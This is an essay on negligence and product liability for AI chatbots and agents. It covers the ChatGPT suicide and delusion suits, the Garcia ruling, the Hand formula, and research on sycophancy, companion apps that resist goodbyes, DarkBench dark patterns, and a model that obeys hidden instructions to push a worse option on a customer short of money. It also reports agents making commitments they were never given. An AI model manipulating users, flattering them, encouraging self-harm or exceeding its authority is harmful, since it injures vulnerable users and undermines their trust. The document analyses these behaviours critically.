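The largest group of suits is now in California, against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family when he wrote about his mental health, and had become his suicide coach. They sued for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence, and also for unfair business practices and wrongful death.

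OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in the weeks before he died. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. OpenAI's terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide and state that users will not rely on the output as their only source of truth.

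Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one judge to handle these and the Raine case together before trial. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted the request in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also known as JCCP 5431, which by then included 12 suits. The order does not merge the cases, and each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to a particular person.

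The original eight suits share a legal theory, which the lawyers' petition sets out. All concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI later withdrew, and harm in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs say OpenAI released the model without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make people psychologically dependent. They point to a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), constant prompting to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour.

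Five of the eight users died: Adam Raine, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and three adults. The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing on their own behalf over what they describe as delusional disorder caused by ChatGPT. Their claims could be harder to win because a court might treat delusions as emotional harm rather than bodily injury. The lawyers call these three cases personal injury actions.

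*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on behalf of individuals on 14 October 2026, the same day that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. According to a Tech Justice Law press release (2026), ChatGPT drew him over three months into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis, from which both are recovering. The lawyers expect the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

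Other plaintiffs blame bad medical advice. A Florida pastor says he delayed getting care because of what ChatGPT told him, until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing the medication keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. These claims are closer to what can go wrong with an agent, because the users relied on the system to get a practical task right.

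The coordinated cases have moved slowly. The February order paused any challenge to the complaints until a trial judge was in place. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By early December, there was no reported trial date or ruling on whether the complaints state valid claims.

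In a related federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself alleges that ChatGPT drove him to it. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a parallel suit in state court was no reason to dismiss or pause the federal one, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that the two cases could proceed at the same time.

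### Is a chatbot a product?

AI companies argue that a chatbot is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. Older authorities give them some support. Florida courts work from a list of example products that are all tangible, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have also refused to treat ideas and words as products in cases where families blamed violent video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* for a killing or a suicide.

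Judge Conway separated the app from the ideas it conveyed. She drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who said the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court had treated that app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea expressed in it. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app was designed without age verification, a way to report problems or a way to exclude indecent material, and that it presented characters with human mannerisms. The judge allowed product claims over the design, reasoning that Sewell's harmful conversations had only been possible because of those alleged defects.

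This distinction is easiest to apply to features like age checks, which a company could add without changing what the model writes, and much harder to apply to sycophancy. OpenAI's training choices may have produced sycophancy, but users encounter it only in the model's text, and a plaintiff can hardly prove it without quoting that text. The California plaintiffs rely heavily on sycophancy, so their judge may have to define the distinction more precisely than Judge Conway needed to.

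The service argument would help an agent developer less, because a missing spending limit or confirmation step is a design choice, like a missing age check, and the plaintiff need not object to anything the agent wrote.

California judges have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2023 a federal judge held that features of social media platforms could be analogous to tangible products, while a state judge described Facebook as closer to a service. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims against several platforms but let the negligence claims continue. A similar ruling would set back the ChatGPT plaintiffs but not end their cases, because they also plead negligence.

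### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which limits courts' power to impose liability for speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but the company relied on its users' right to receive information. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for them, much as courts had once allowed a beer vendor to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the vendor could not sell to.

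The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech. Judge Conway replied that a resemblance was not enough and that the company had to explain how the output was expressive. She drew on a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

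That is the weakest part of her ruling. People use chatbots to learn things, discuss ideas and write stories, and it would be odd if the government could ban a chatbot's answers about politics without raising a free speech question. A right to receive information also seems to depend more on the reader than on how the text was produced.

The plaintiffs' better reply is that their case survives even if the output is speech, because a rule requiring age checks or a warning to parents does not punish anyone for expressing an idea. This reply works only for the claims about design, so the problem with sycophancy comes up again. Another judge may soon consider the issue. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a federal suit by the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting.

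### Does Section 230 give immunity?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue Facebook over another user's post. Judge Conway did not rule on Section 230 in *Garcia*, where the defendants relied on the First Amendment instead. OpenAI invoked it in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

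The plaintiffs reply that nobody else wrote ChatGPT's messages. The immunity does not protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content, and a company that trains and runs a model seems to be at least partly responsible for its output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023, during argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations. OpenAI could respond that its models learn from other people's writing and answer users' prompts. But human authors also learn from other people's writing, and nobody thinks those people wrote the new book.

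Plaintiffs can also argue that they are suing over the company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed crash, and the parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 did not apply because the claim did not depend on anything other people had posted.

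The Section 230 defence is strongest when a system passes on someone else's text unchanged. If an agent shows a user a hotel's own description of its rooms and the description is false, the defence may well protect the agent's provider. If the agent then pays a fraudulent invoice it found on the same page, the user's complaint is about the payment and has little to do with treating the provider as a publisher.

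### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Negligence law traditionally treated suicide as the free act of the person who died, so no one else's carelessness counted as its legal cause. In *Garcia*, the issue came up only in the argument about duty, and Judge Conway did not separately decide whether the suicide broke the chain of causation.

California's rule on negligence liability for suicide goes back to *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant can be liable if their negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted. This may be why the plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated cases attribute all five deaths to an "AI-related delusional disorder" as well as to suicidal thoughts. They must then prove the state of mind of someone who has died, though the chat logs are unusually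 good evidence.

Four of the complaints also allege that OpenAI violated a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that the violation counts as negligence in itself. The word "deliberately" is an obstacle if OpenAI was merely careless about what its model would write, which is the same gap that Ramakrishnan describes.

OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's history raises a separate factual question, whether he would have died anyway. If the history is as OpenAI describes, this is probably the company's best argument, but it is not a complete answer, because the law does not excuse a defendant for making a vulnerable person worse. The 100 referrals to help are evidence that OpenAI had taken precautions, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. The Raines can ask why it did not stop or alert someone.

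The argument that misuse was unforeseeable is weak. JURIST notes that in October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide on ChatGPT every week. Since the company can count such conversations, it can foresee them, even if its terms of service forbid them. A jury may still assign part of the blame to a user who broke those terms, but in California that would only reduce the damages, not defeat the plaintiff's claim.

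### The social media trials

Suits over addictive social media are a few years ahead of those over AI and raise many of the same issues. Families, school districts and others have brought thousands of claims. According to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the first test trials were expected to begin before Judge Kuhl in January. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said the design of their platforms had addicted her as a child.

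Meta had argued that the woman's troubles had other causes, as OpenAI does about Adam Raine. The verdict shows that jurors can accept that a product's design contributed to psychological harm even when the person had other difficulties. It also shows that plaintiffs can win on negligence after losing the argument that a platform is a product. But the verdict does not bind other courts, and the woman, unlike Raine, was alive to testify.

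Plaintiffs may find Section 230 easier to overcome in chatbot cases than in social media cases. Social media plaintiffs had to separate the harm done by features such as endless scrolling from the harm done by other users' posts, for which the law generally gives platforms immunity. A chatbot company cannot as easily argue that someone else wrote the messages, because its own model generated them.

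## How is it judged whether a developer took reasonable care?

In an American negligence case, the judge decides whether the developer owed a duty, and the jury usually decides whether the developer breached it. Jurors must weigh the risk against the burden of preventing it, as a reasonable person in the developer's position would have at the time. An AI developer will probably have to meet a higher standard than an ordinary user because it is an expert in its field, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out.

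### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand expressed these considerations as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944, two men from a tug carelessly adjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, at a Manhattan pier. The barge broke loose and drifted downriver, where a tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it lost its cargo and sank. The man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the previous afternoon and had not come back.

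The barge's owner wanted other companies to pay for all of this, so the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if B is less than P times L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the risk was greater in a crowded harbour or when a storm was approaching, and that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was a good excuse. The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, so the formula began as a test of the victim's own care. A court could apply it to a user who approves a purchase without reading the details.

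Economists like the formula because it gives companies a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The legal scholar Gregory Keating objects to using it for physical harm, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. An injury can take away a person's ability to run their own life, so Keating thinks companies should prevent injuries as far as they reasonably can, even when a precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. His objection is strong when a chatbot might contribute to a suicide, but much weaker when an agent buys the wrong thing, because money can make up for a financial loss.

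Developers could also abuse the formula. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, they are likely to argue that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. The paper warns against trusting predictions of benefit from companies whose lawyers say that harm is impossible to predict. A simpler answer is that B is the burden of a particular precaution. A developer that left out a confirmation screen has to show that the screen was too burdensome. The general usefulness of agents doesn't count towards that burden, because an agent with the screen would be nearly as useful.

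### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the example assumes that users can recover purely financial losses, which American negligence law often doesn't allow.

An agent makes 10 million purchases a year, of which 5,000 are wrong. Each wrong purchase costs the user $120 on average, so users lose $600,000 a year. A confirmation step would catch 80% of the errors, but it would cost $200,000 to build and take five seconds of the user's time per purchase. If users' time is worth $20 an hour, each confirmation costs them about 2.8 cents.

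If the agent asks for confirmation of every purchase, the step prevents $480,000 of loss and costs about $478,000 in the first year. These amounts are so close that the provider could argue either choice is reasonable. But if the most expensive 10% of purchases account for 90% of the loss, the provider could require confirmation for only those.

| Purchases confirmed | Loss prevented | Cost of building | Users' time | Total cost |
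|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dearest 10% | $432,000 | $200,000 | $28,000 | $228,000 |
| Extending the step to the other 90% | $48,000 | none | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| All purchases | $480,000 | $200,000 | $278,000 | $478,000 |

Confirming the expensive purchases costs about $228,000 and saves $432,000, so under the formula a provider that skips this step has failed to take reasonable care. Confirming the cheap purchases as well costs another $250,000 and saves only $48,000 more, so a provider that leaves them unconfirmed has still taken reasonable care. Jurors who compared only "confirm everything" with "confirm nothing" would miss the best option, which is to confirm only the expensive purchases. The provider's lawyers would have an incentive to present only those two choices.

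The result depends on whether users read what they confirm. If they caught fewer than about 42% of errors, asking them to confirm expensive purchases would cost more than it saved in the first year. It would still be worthwhile over several years, since the provider pays the $200,000 only once. Asking about every purchase might also teach users to click without looking. If that reduced the share of errors caught in expensive purchases from 80% to 70%, users would lose another $54,000, more than the extra confirmations would save.

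Even with the step for expensive purchases, errors would cost users $168,000 a year. Under negligence law, users would bear that loss themselves because the provider took reasonable care.

### What other companies do

A provider without a confirmation step might reply that its competitors don't have one either. The leading case on this defence is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), another of Learned Hand's maritime opinions. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Hand wrote that with working radio receivers, the crews would have heard weather warnings in time to take shelter.

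Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios. The others relied at most on their crews' private sets, and the sets on these two tugs were not working. Hand held the tugs' owner responsible because an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that a company has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other company does.

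Custom still counts as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether a barge needed someone aboard at night and suggested that the custom of the harbour might settle the question.

The AI agent industry does not yet have a settled custom. Yao describes how Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, can ask for approval before certain risky steps. For personal agents that run on a schedule, a single permission prompt during setup does little to control what they do weeks later. A plaintiff could use the coding agents as Hand used the one company with radios, to show that the precaution is available and affordable. But Yao notes that these approvals guard against technical risks, such as running a harmful command. They may not be triggered when an agent is about to commit its user to a large payment.

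An official standard could make custom easier to prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a future standard from NIST, the American standards agency, might become accepted practice, and that following it would help developers defend themselves. If courts treated developers as they treat doctors, custom would matter more, because courts mostly judge doctors by what other doctors do. That would be a poor rule for such a young industry, because it would let companies set their own standard of care before anyone knew which precautions worked.

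### Proof by a safer design

Plaintiffs have a better chance if they can name the precaution the developer should have taken. In a product liability claim, evidence of that precaution can also show a reasonable alternative design. It helps if a competitor's product, or another product from the same company, already includes the precaution.

The precaution must also have been able to prevent this particular harm. A spending cap would not have helped the Lisbon user, because three nights in March cost no more than the user had agreed to spend. A preview showing the dates and the words "non-refundable" probably would have helped. The developer can answer that the precaution would make the agent slow or annoying, and the plaintiff then needs figures like those in the example. Most of the real figures, such as error counts, refund requests and test results, will be in the developer's records,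 so the plaintiff may not see them until the developer has to hand them over.

Another approach is to judge the agent's record instead of the developer's precautions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for everyone doing the same task, human or AI. A court could apply this test without understanding how the system works.

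But the test would excuse developers who ignore cheap improvements. Suppose people and other agents buy the wrong thing once in 500 purchases. The agent in the example errs once in 2,000, so it would pass without a confirmation step, even though the step would save users far more than it cost. An agent that handled most of the world's purchases would also pull the average towards its own error rate. Ramakrishnan makes a similar objection about doctors who all use the same diagnostic model.

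### Must the developer foresee the exact act?

A developer is not careless for failing to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would have anticipated. This rule is hard to apply to agents because they find their own means of reaching a goal. Nobody told the agent in the Davos case to buy a sponsorship, and its developer could probably say truthfully that nobody had predicted it would. If liability required the exact act to be foreseeable, developers would seldom be liable, and those who made the least predictable agents would have the best defence.

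Most American courts do not require this when they decide whether someone breached a duty of care. Abungu borrows an example from another scholar, Jonathan Cardi. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. The damages differ enormously, but the friends were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

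Proximate cause requires a closer look at what actually happened, but courts usually still focus on the general kind of injury. In one case, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Courts held that both injuries were foreseeable. A sufficiently unexpected chain of events can still defeat a claim, so developers will be able to contest proximate cause.

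Abungu thinks the worst obstacle for plaintiffs comes before the question of reasonable care, when the judge decides whether there was a duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's act would endanger her. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage. New York judges still examine the particular facts closely, which lets them end a case before a jury hears it.

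Suppose a hospital uses an agent to assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer may argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted the mistake, because it arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under New York's approach, the developer could win on that argument without a trial.

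Abungu proposes that judges treat a whole category of harm as foreseeable when they decide duty. The category would include any personal injury that results from an agent's malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing something its makers did not intend). The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careful and whether the injury was too remote. Florida already has much the same rule, so the judge in *Garcia* could find a duty without asking whether anyone had foreseen a particular message.

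Abungu argues that developers should not be able to use their models' unpredictability as an excuse, because they chose it for their own benefit. They could have built simpler and more transparent models, such as decision trees, but they preferred the better performance of large neural networks, whose workings nobody fully understands. They also chose to let those models make many decisions on their own.

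A developer whose agent books hotels from requests in ordinary English has little choice but to use an opaque model, because a decision tree can't do this. It can still decide what the agent may do without asking. For example, it can limit how much money the agent spends, even if it can't predict how the agent will spend it.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Keating object that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries cannot make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter to breach and proximate cause, and that the duty might encourage general precautions. The second reply is stronger. A spending cap limits losses whether the agent misreads a price, follows instructions planted by a stranger or acts on a plan nobody gave it. When one affordable precaution would block a whole class of harm, the developer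 only needs to foresee the class. The unpredictability of a particular act is a good excuse only if preventing the harm would have required predicting that act.

Courts would still have to decide how broadly to describe the class of harm. A description as broad as "something may go wrong" would make the test meaningless, because that is foreseeable with any product. Starting from the powers the developer gave the agent would be more useful. An agent that can write to strangers and negotiate can also make promises, so its developer should foresee that it may promise money without permission, even if nobody anticipated the specific case of Davos.

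English lawyers have reached a similar view. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes on its own. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, under the statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain. That probably leaves a company that builds a booking agent more exposed than the company that trained the underlying model. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier statements from the Taskforce.

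### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Jurors may struggle to judge whether a developer trained a model carefully. Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" would let them check the finished product for specific features instead. Despite its name, the standard tests the developer's care and places no duty on the agent.

Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together. When two people share a plan, each knows roughly what the other intends to do and adjusts to it. A user who gives an agent a goal may feel that they share a plan in this way, but the agent chooses the means, which may include something the user would never have accepted. The standard has four requirements:

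- Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe what it is about to do and get the user's approval. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects other people, involves a material amount of money or has legal consequences.
- When the agent gives advice that a user might rely on for an important decision, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, the system must check from time to time that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer might require the user to renew permissions, for instance, or limit how many times the agent can use its tools.
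- The company that controls the records must keep a log of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter. If the log is missing or incomplete, a court may draw conclusions against that company.

The standard works well in the Davos case because it would have required the agent to get approval before agreeing to pay 24,000 francs. A cap on card payments might not have been enough, because the agent did the damage by promising to pay.

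The standard's requirements are less clear in the worked example. Every purchase affects a seller, and many are irreversible. Read literally, the standard would require the agent to get approval for all 10 million purchases, including the cheap ones for which approval costs about five times what it saves. Yao presumably has larger commitments in mind but does not say how much money is material.

If errors are equally common at every price, 2,500 confirmations prevent one wrong purchase. At 2.8 cents each, they take about $69 worth of users' time. Under the Hand formula, a provider that has already built the confirmation step should therefore ask for approval when a mistake would cost the user more than about $69.

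If a user makes an informed and specific choice to turn approvals off, Yao would let that choice reduce what the user can recover, but would not excuse the developer for everything the agent did afterwards. For example, a user who lets an agent send replies on its own has not agreed to let it invent accusations about other people.

The standard's main attraction is that a court can check whether a feature exists without having to understand the model. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, likewise propose treating a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. But a confirmation screen would pass this check even if nobody read it. Yao accepts that users may get used to approving everything and that the standard still needs testing. The four requirements are probably most useful as a list of precautions that a developer should have to explain leaving out.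 Jurors should ask how much harm the included precautions prevented, and the log would help them answer that.

### A duty to find out

The Hand formula is of little use if nobody knows how often errors occur. A user who makes 20 purchases a year through the agent in the example would see an error about once a century and would take it for bad luck. Only the provider can see all 5,000 errors. Negligence law partly deals with this problem, because jurors consider what a developer should have known as well as what it knew.

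Lange (2026) argues for a stronger duty in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. Lange regards a company that runs an assistant for long-term users as a fiduciary, and a fiduciary's duty of care includes finding out what it needs to know. Over several months, a user may become dependent on an assistant or lose touch with reality too gradually to notice, although no single exchange looks alarming. The company can find such patterns by comparing many users. Lange argues that a company that could look for them and doesn't has already breached its duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm.

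To meet the duty, a company would have to monitor its users as a group and set its thresholds to catch slow changes as well as sudden crises. It would also need written procedures for handling any problems it found, including who was responsible. The duty extends only to reasonable inquiries, but Lange would not let the company decide which inquiries are reasonable. Independent reviewers would examine its claims about cost, with access to its data and cost models and the right to publish their findings.

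Ordinary negligence law does not go this far. A developer that fails to look for a problem is liable only if somebody is injured and the plaintiff shows that looking would have helped to prevent the injury. Lange writes mainly about how companies should organise themselves, not about when individuals can sue, and the argument depends on the company being a fiduciary, which is disputed. But the central point fits negligence law quite well. A provider that never counted its agent's errors should not be able to plead that it didn't know how common they were.

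Lange acknowledges that a duty to detect what users miss would reduce their privacy, because a company would have to observe them more closely and would gain more power over them. A company might also use privacy as a pretext, by designing its system so that it cannot see harmful patterns and then saying that it was protecting its users. For Lange, such a design legitimately limits what care requires if the company chose it to protect privacy, but is an evasion if the company chose it to avoid knowing about harm. Lange does not try to settle how the duty should be balanced against privacy, encryption and consent.

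Reasons are an unreliable basis for this distinction, because a company can have both at once and will put only the respectable one in writing. A better test would be whether the company could have found the harm less intrusively. For wrong purchases it usually could, since refund requests and cancellations reveal a good deal about the error rate without anyone reading a conversation. Signs that a user is becoming delusional appear mainly in the conversations themselves. Studying volunteers' chats would reveal some of these cases, but the volunteers may not resemble the users most at risk. Any wider search would reduce users' privacy to some extent, and a court applying the Hand formula should count that loss as part of the burden of precaution.

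## What would care require against manipulative design?

Manipulation by an agent is harder for a user to notice than a mistake such as booking the wrong month, because the user may be happy with the outcome and the agent may be doing exactly what its provider wanted. Jurors also need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary selling before they can decide whether a developer took enough care to prevent it.

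### Manipulation, persuasion and bad advice

Suppose an airline customer asks the airline's chat assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) put this question to a model 20 times, and it recommended the refund every time. When they added a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, the model recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

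If the assistant had misread the voucher as worth $450, its advice would have been bad but not manipulative. If it had pointed out that the voucher never expired and that the customer flew every month, it would have been persuading with facts the customer could check.

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons that people can examine for themselves, while manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats manipulation as a harm in itself ("process harm"), even when it fails, and separately considers whether it left the person worse off ("outcome harm").

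Negligence law covers only the second kind of harm, so a customer who sees through the voucher pitch and takes the refund has no claim. The DeepMind definition also requires the manipulator to act deliberately, which suits a con artist better than a language model. Because a careless company can build a manipulative product without meaning to, a duty of care needs a definition that doesn't require intent. Under such a definition, manipulative design influences users by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment, in a way that benefits someone else.

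People can apply this standard fairly consistently if the question is narrow enough, though developers will say it is too vague for a jury. Jiang and colleagues had two people label 300 replies by hand and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the company's preferred option and 0.69 on whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed. Jurors would probably do better if asked whether the assistant used a customer's money worries to sell her the worse option than if asked whether it was manipulative.

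### Flattery and agreement

The best-studied form of manipulative design is sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

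They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for some and not for others. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who judged invented conflicts. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference, which suggests that a disclosure label won't solve the problem.

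These experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no AI to talk to. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI, though the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people.

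A difference of 0.19 points is not an injury, so no plaintiff could recover damages for it. Experiments like these are more useful for proving breach, because they show what a reasonable developer could have foreseen. They also report averages, and a small average effect can include severe effects on a few people.

### Pressure to stay

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app a chance to stop them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. PolyBuzz responded with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did.

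In an experiment to test whether the tactics work, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies at random, and people could leave or keep talking. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated the company behind them.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would quit the app (0–100) | Company deserves to be sued (0–100) |
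|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 17 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 17 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 37 |
| Demanding an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 20 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 16 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 31 |

Promising "one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest, but it annoyed them no more than a plain goodbye did. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would therefore miss the most effective tactic.

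Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained much of the extra typing that the cruder replies provoked. People did not stay out of enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

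An extra 82 seconds of chat doesn't injure anyone, but the finding matters more for people who talk to an AI companion for hours every night. No one has run this experiment on such people, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

### Feigned feelings and tricks of presentation

A companion that claims to need the user is also pretending to have feelings. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a "dark pattern", a term designers coined for websites that trick visitors. Familiar examples are a "decline" button labelled "No, I like paying full price" and an account that users can delete only from a desktop computer.

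*DarkBench* is a set of 660 prompts covering six such patterns: pretending to be human, sycophancy, fostering a false friendship to retain the user, favouring the developer's own brand, "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it), and willingness to produce harmful material. The last isn't really manipulation of the user, though leaving it out barely changes the average.

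Across 14 models, the patterns appeared in 48% of responses, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common at 79%, and sycophancy the least common at 13%. These figures overstate what ordinary users saw, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour. The models are also long out of date, so the categories are now more useful than the scores. Sneaking should worry agent developers most. If an agent's summary of a hotel's cancellation terms makes them sound more generous than they are, the user may approve a booking based on false information.

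Manipulative design by third parties can also mislead an agent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions experiments in which agents followed dark patterns on test websites. An agent might therefore leave a pre-ticked insurance box ticked and spend the user's money on cover the user would have declined.

### Hidden goals and vulnerable customers

The voucher example comes from the largest recent test of whether models exploit what customers tell them. Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options. They found which option a model preferred without instructions, then told it to sell the other. They paired each message in which a customer disclosed a problem with one that was identical except for a single sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models.

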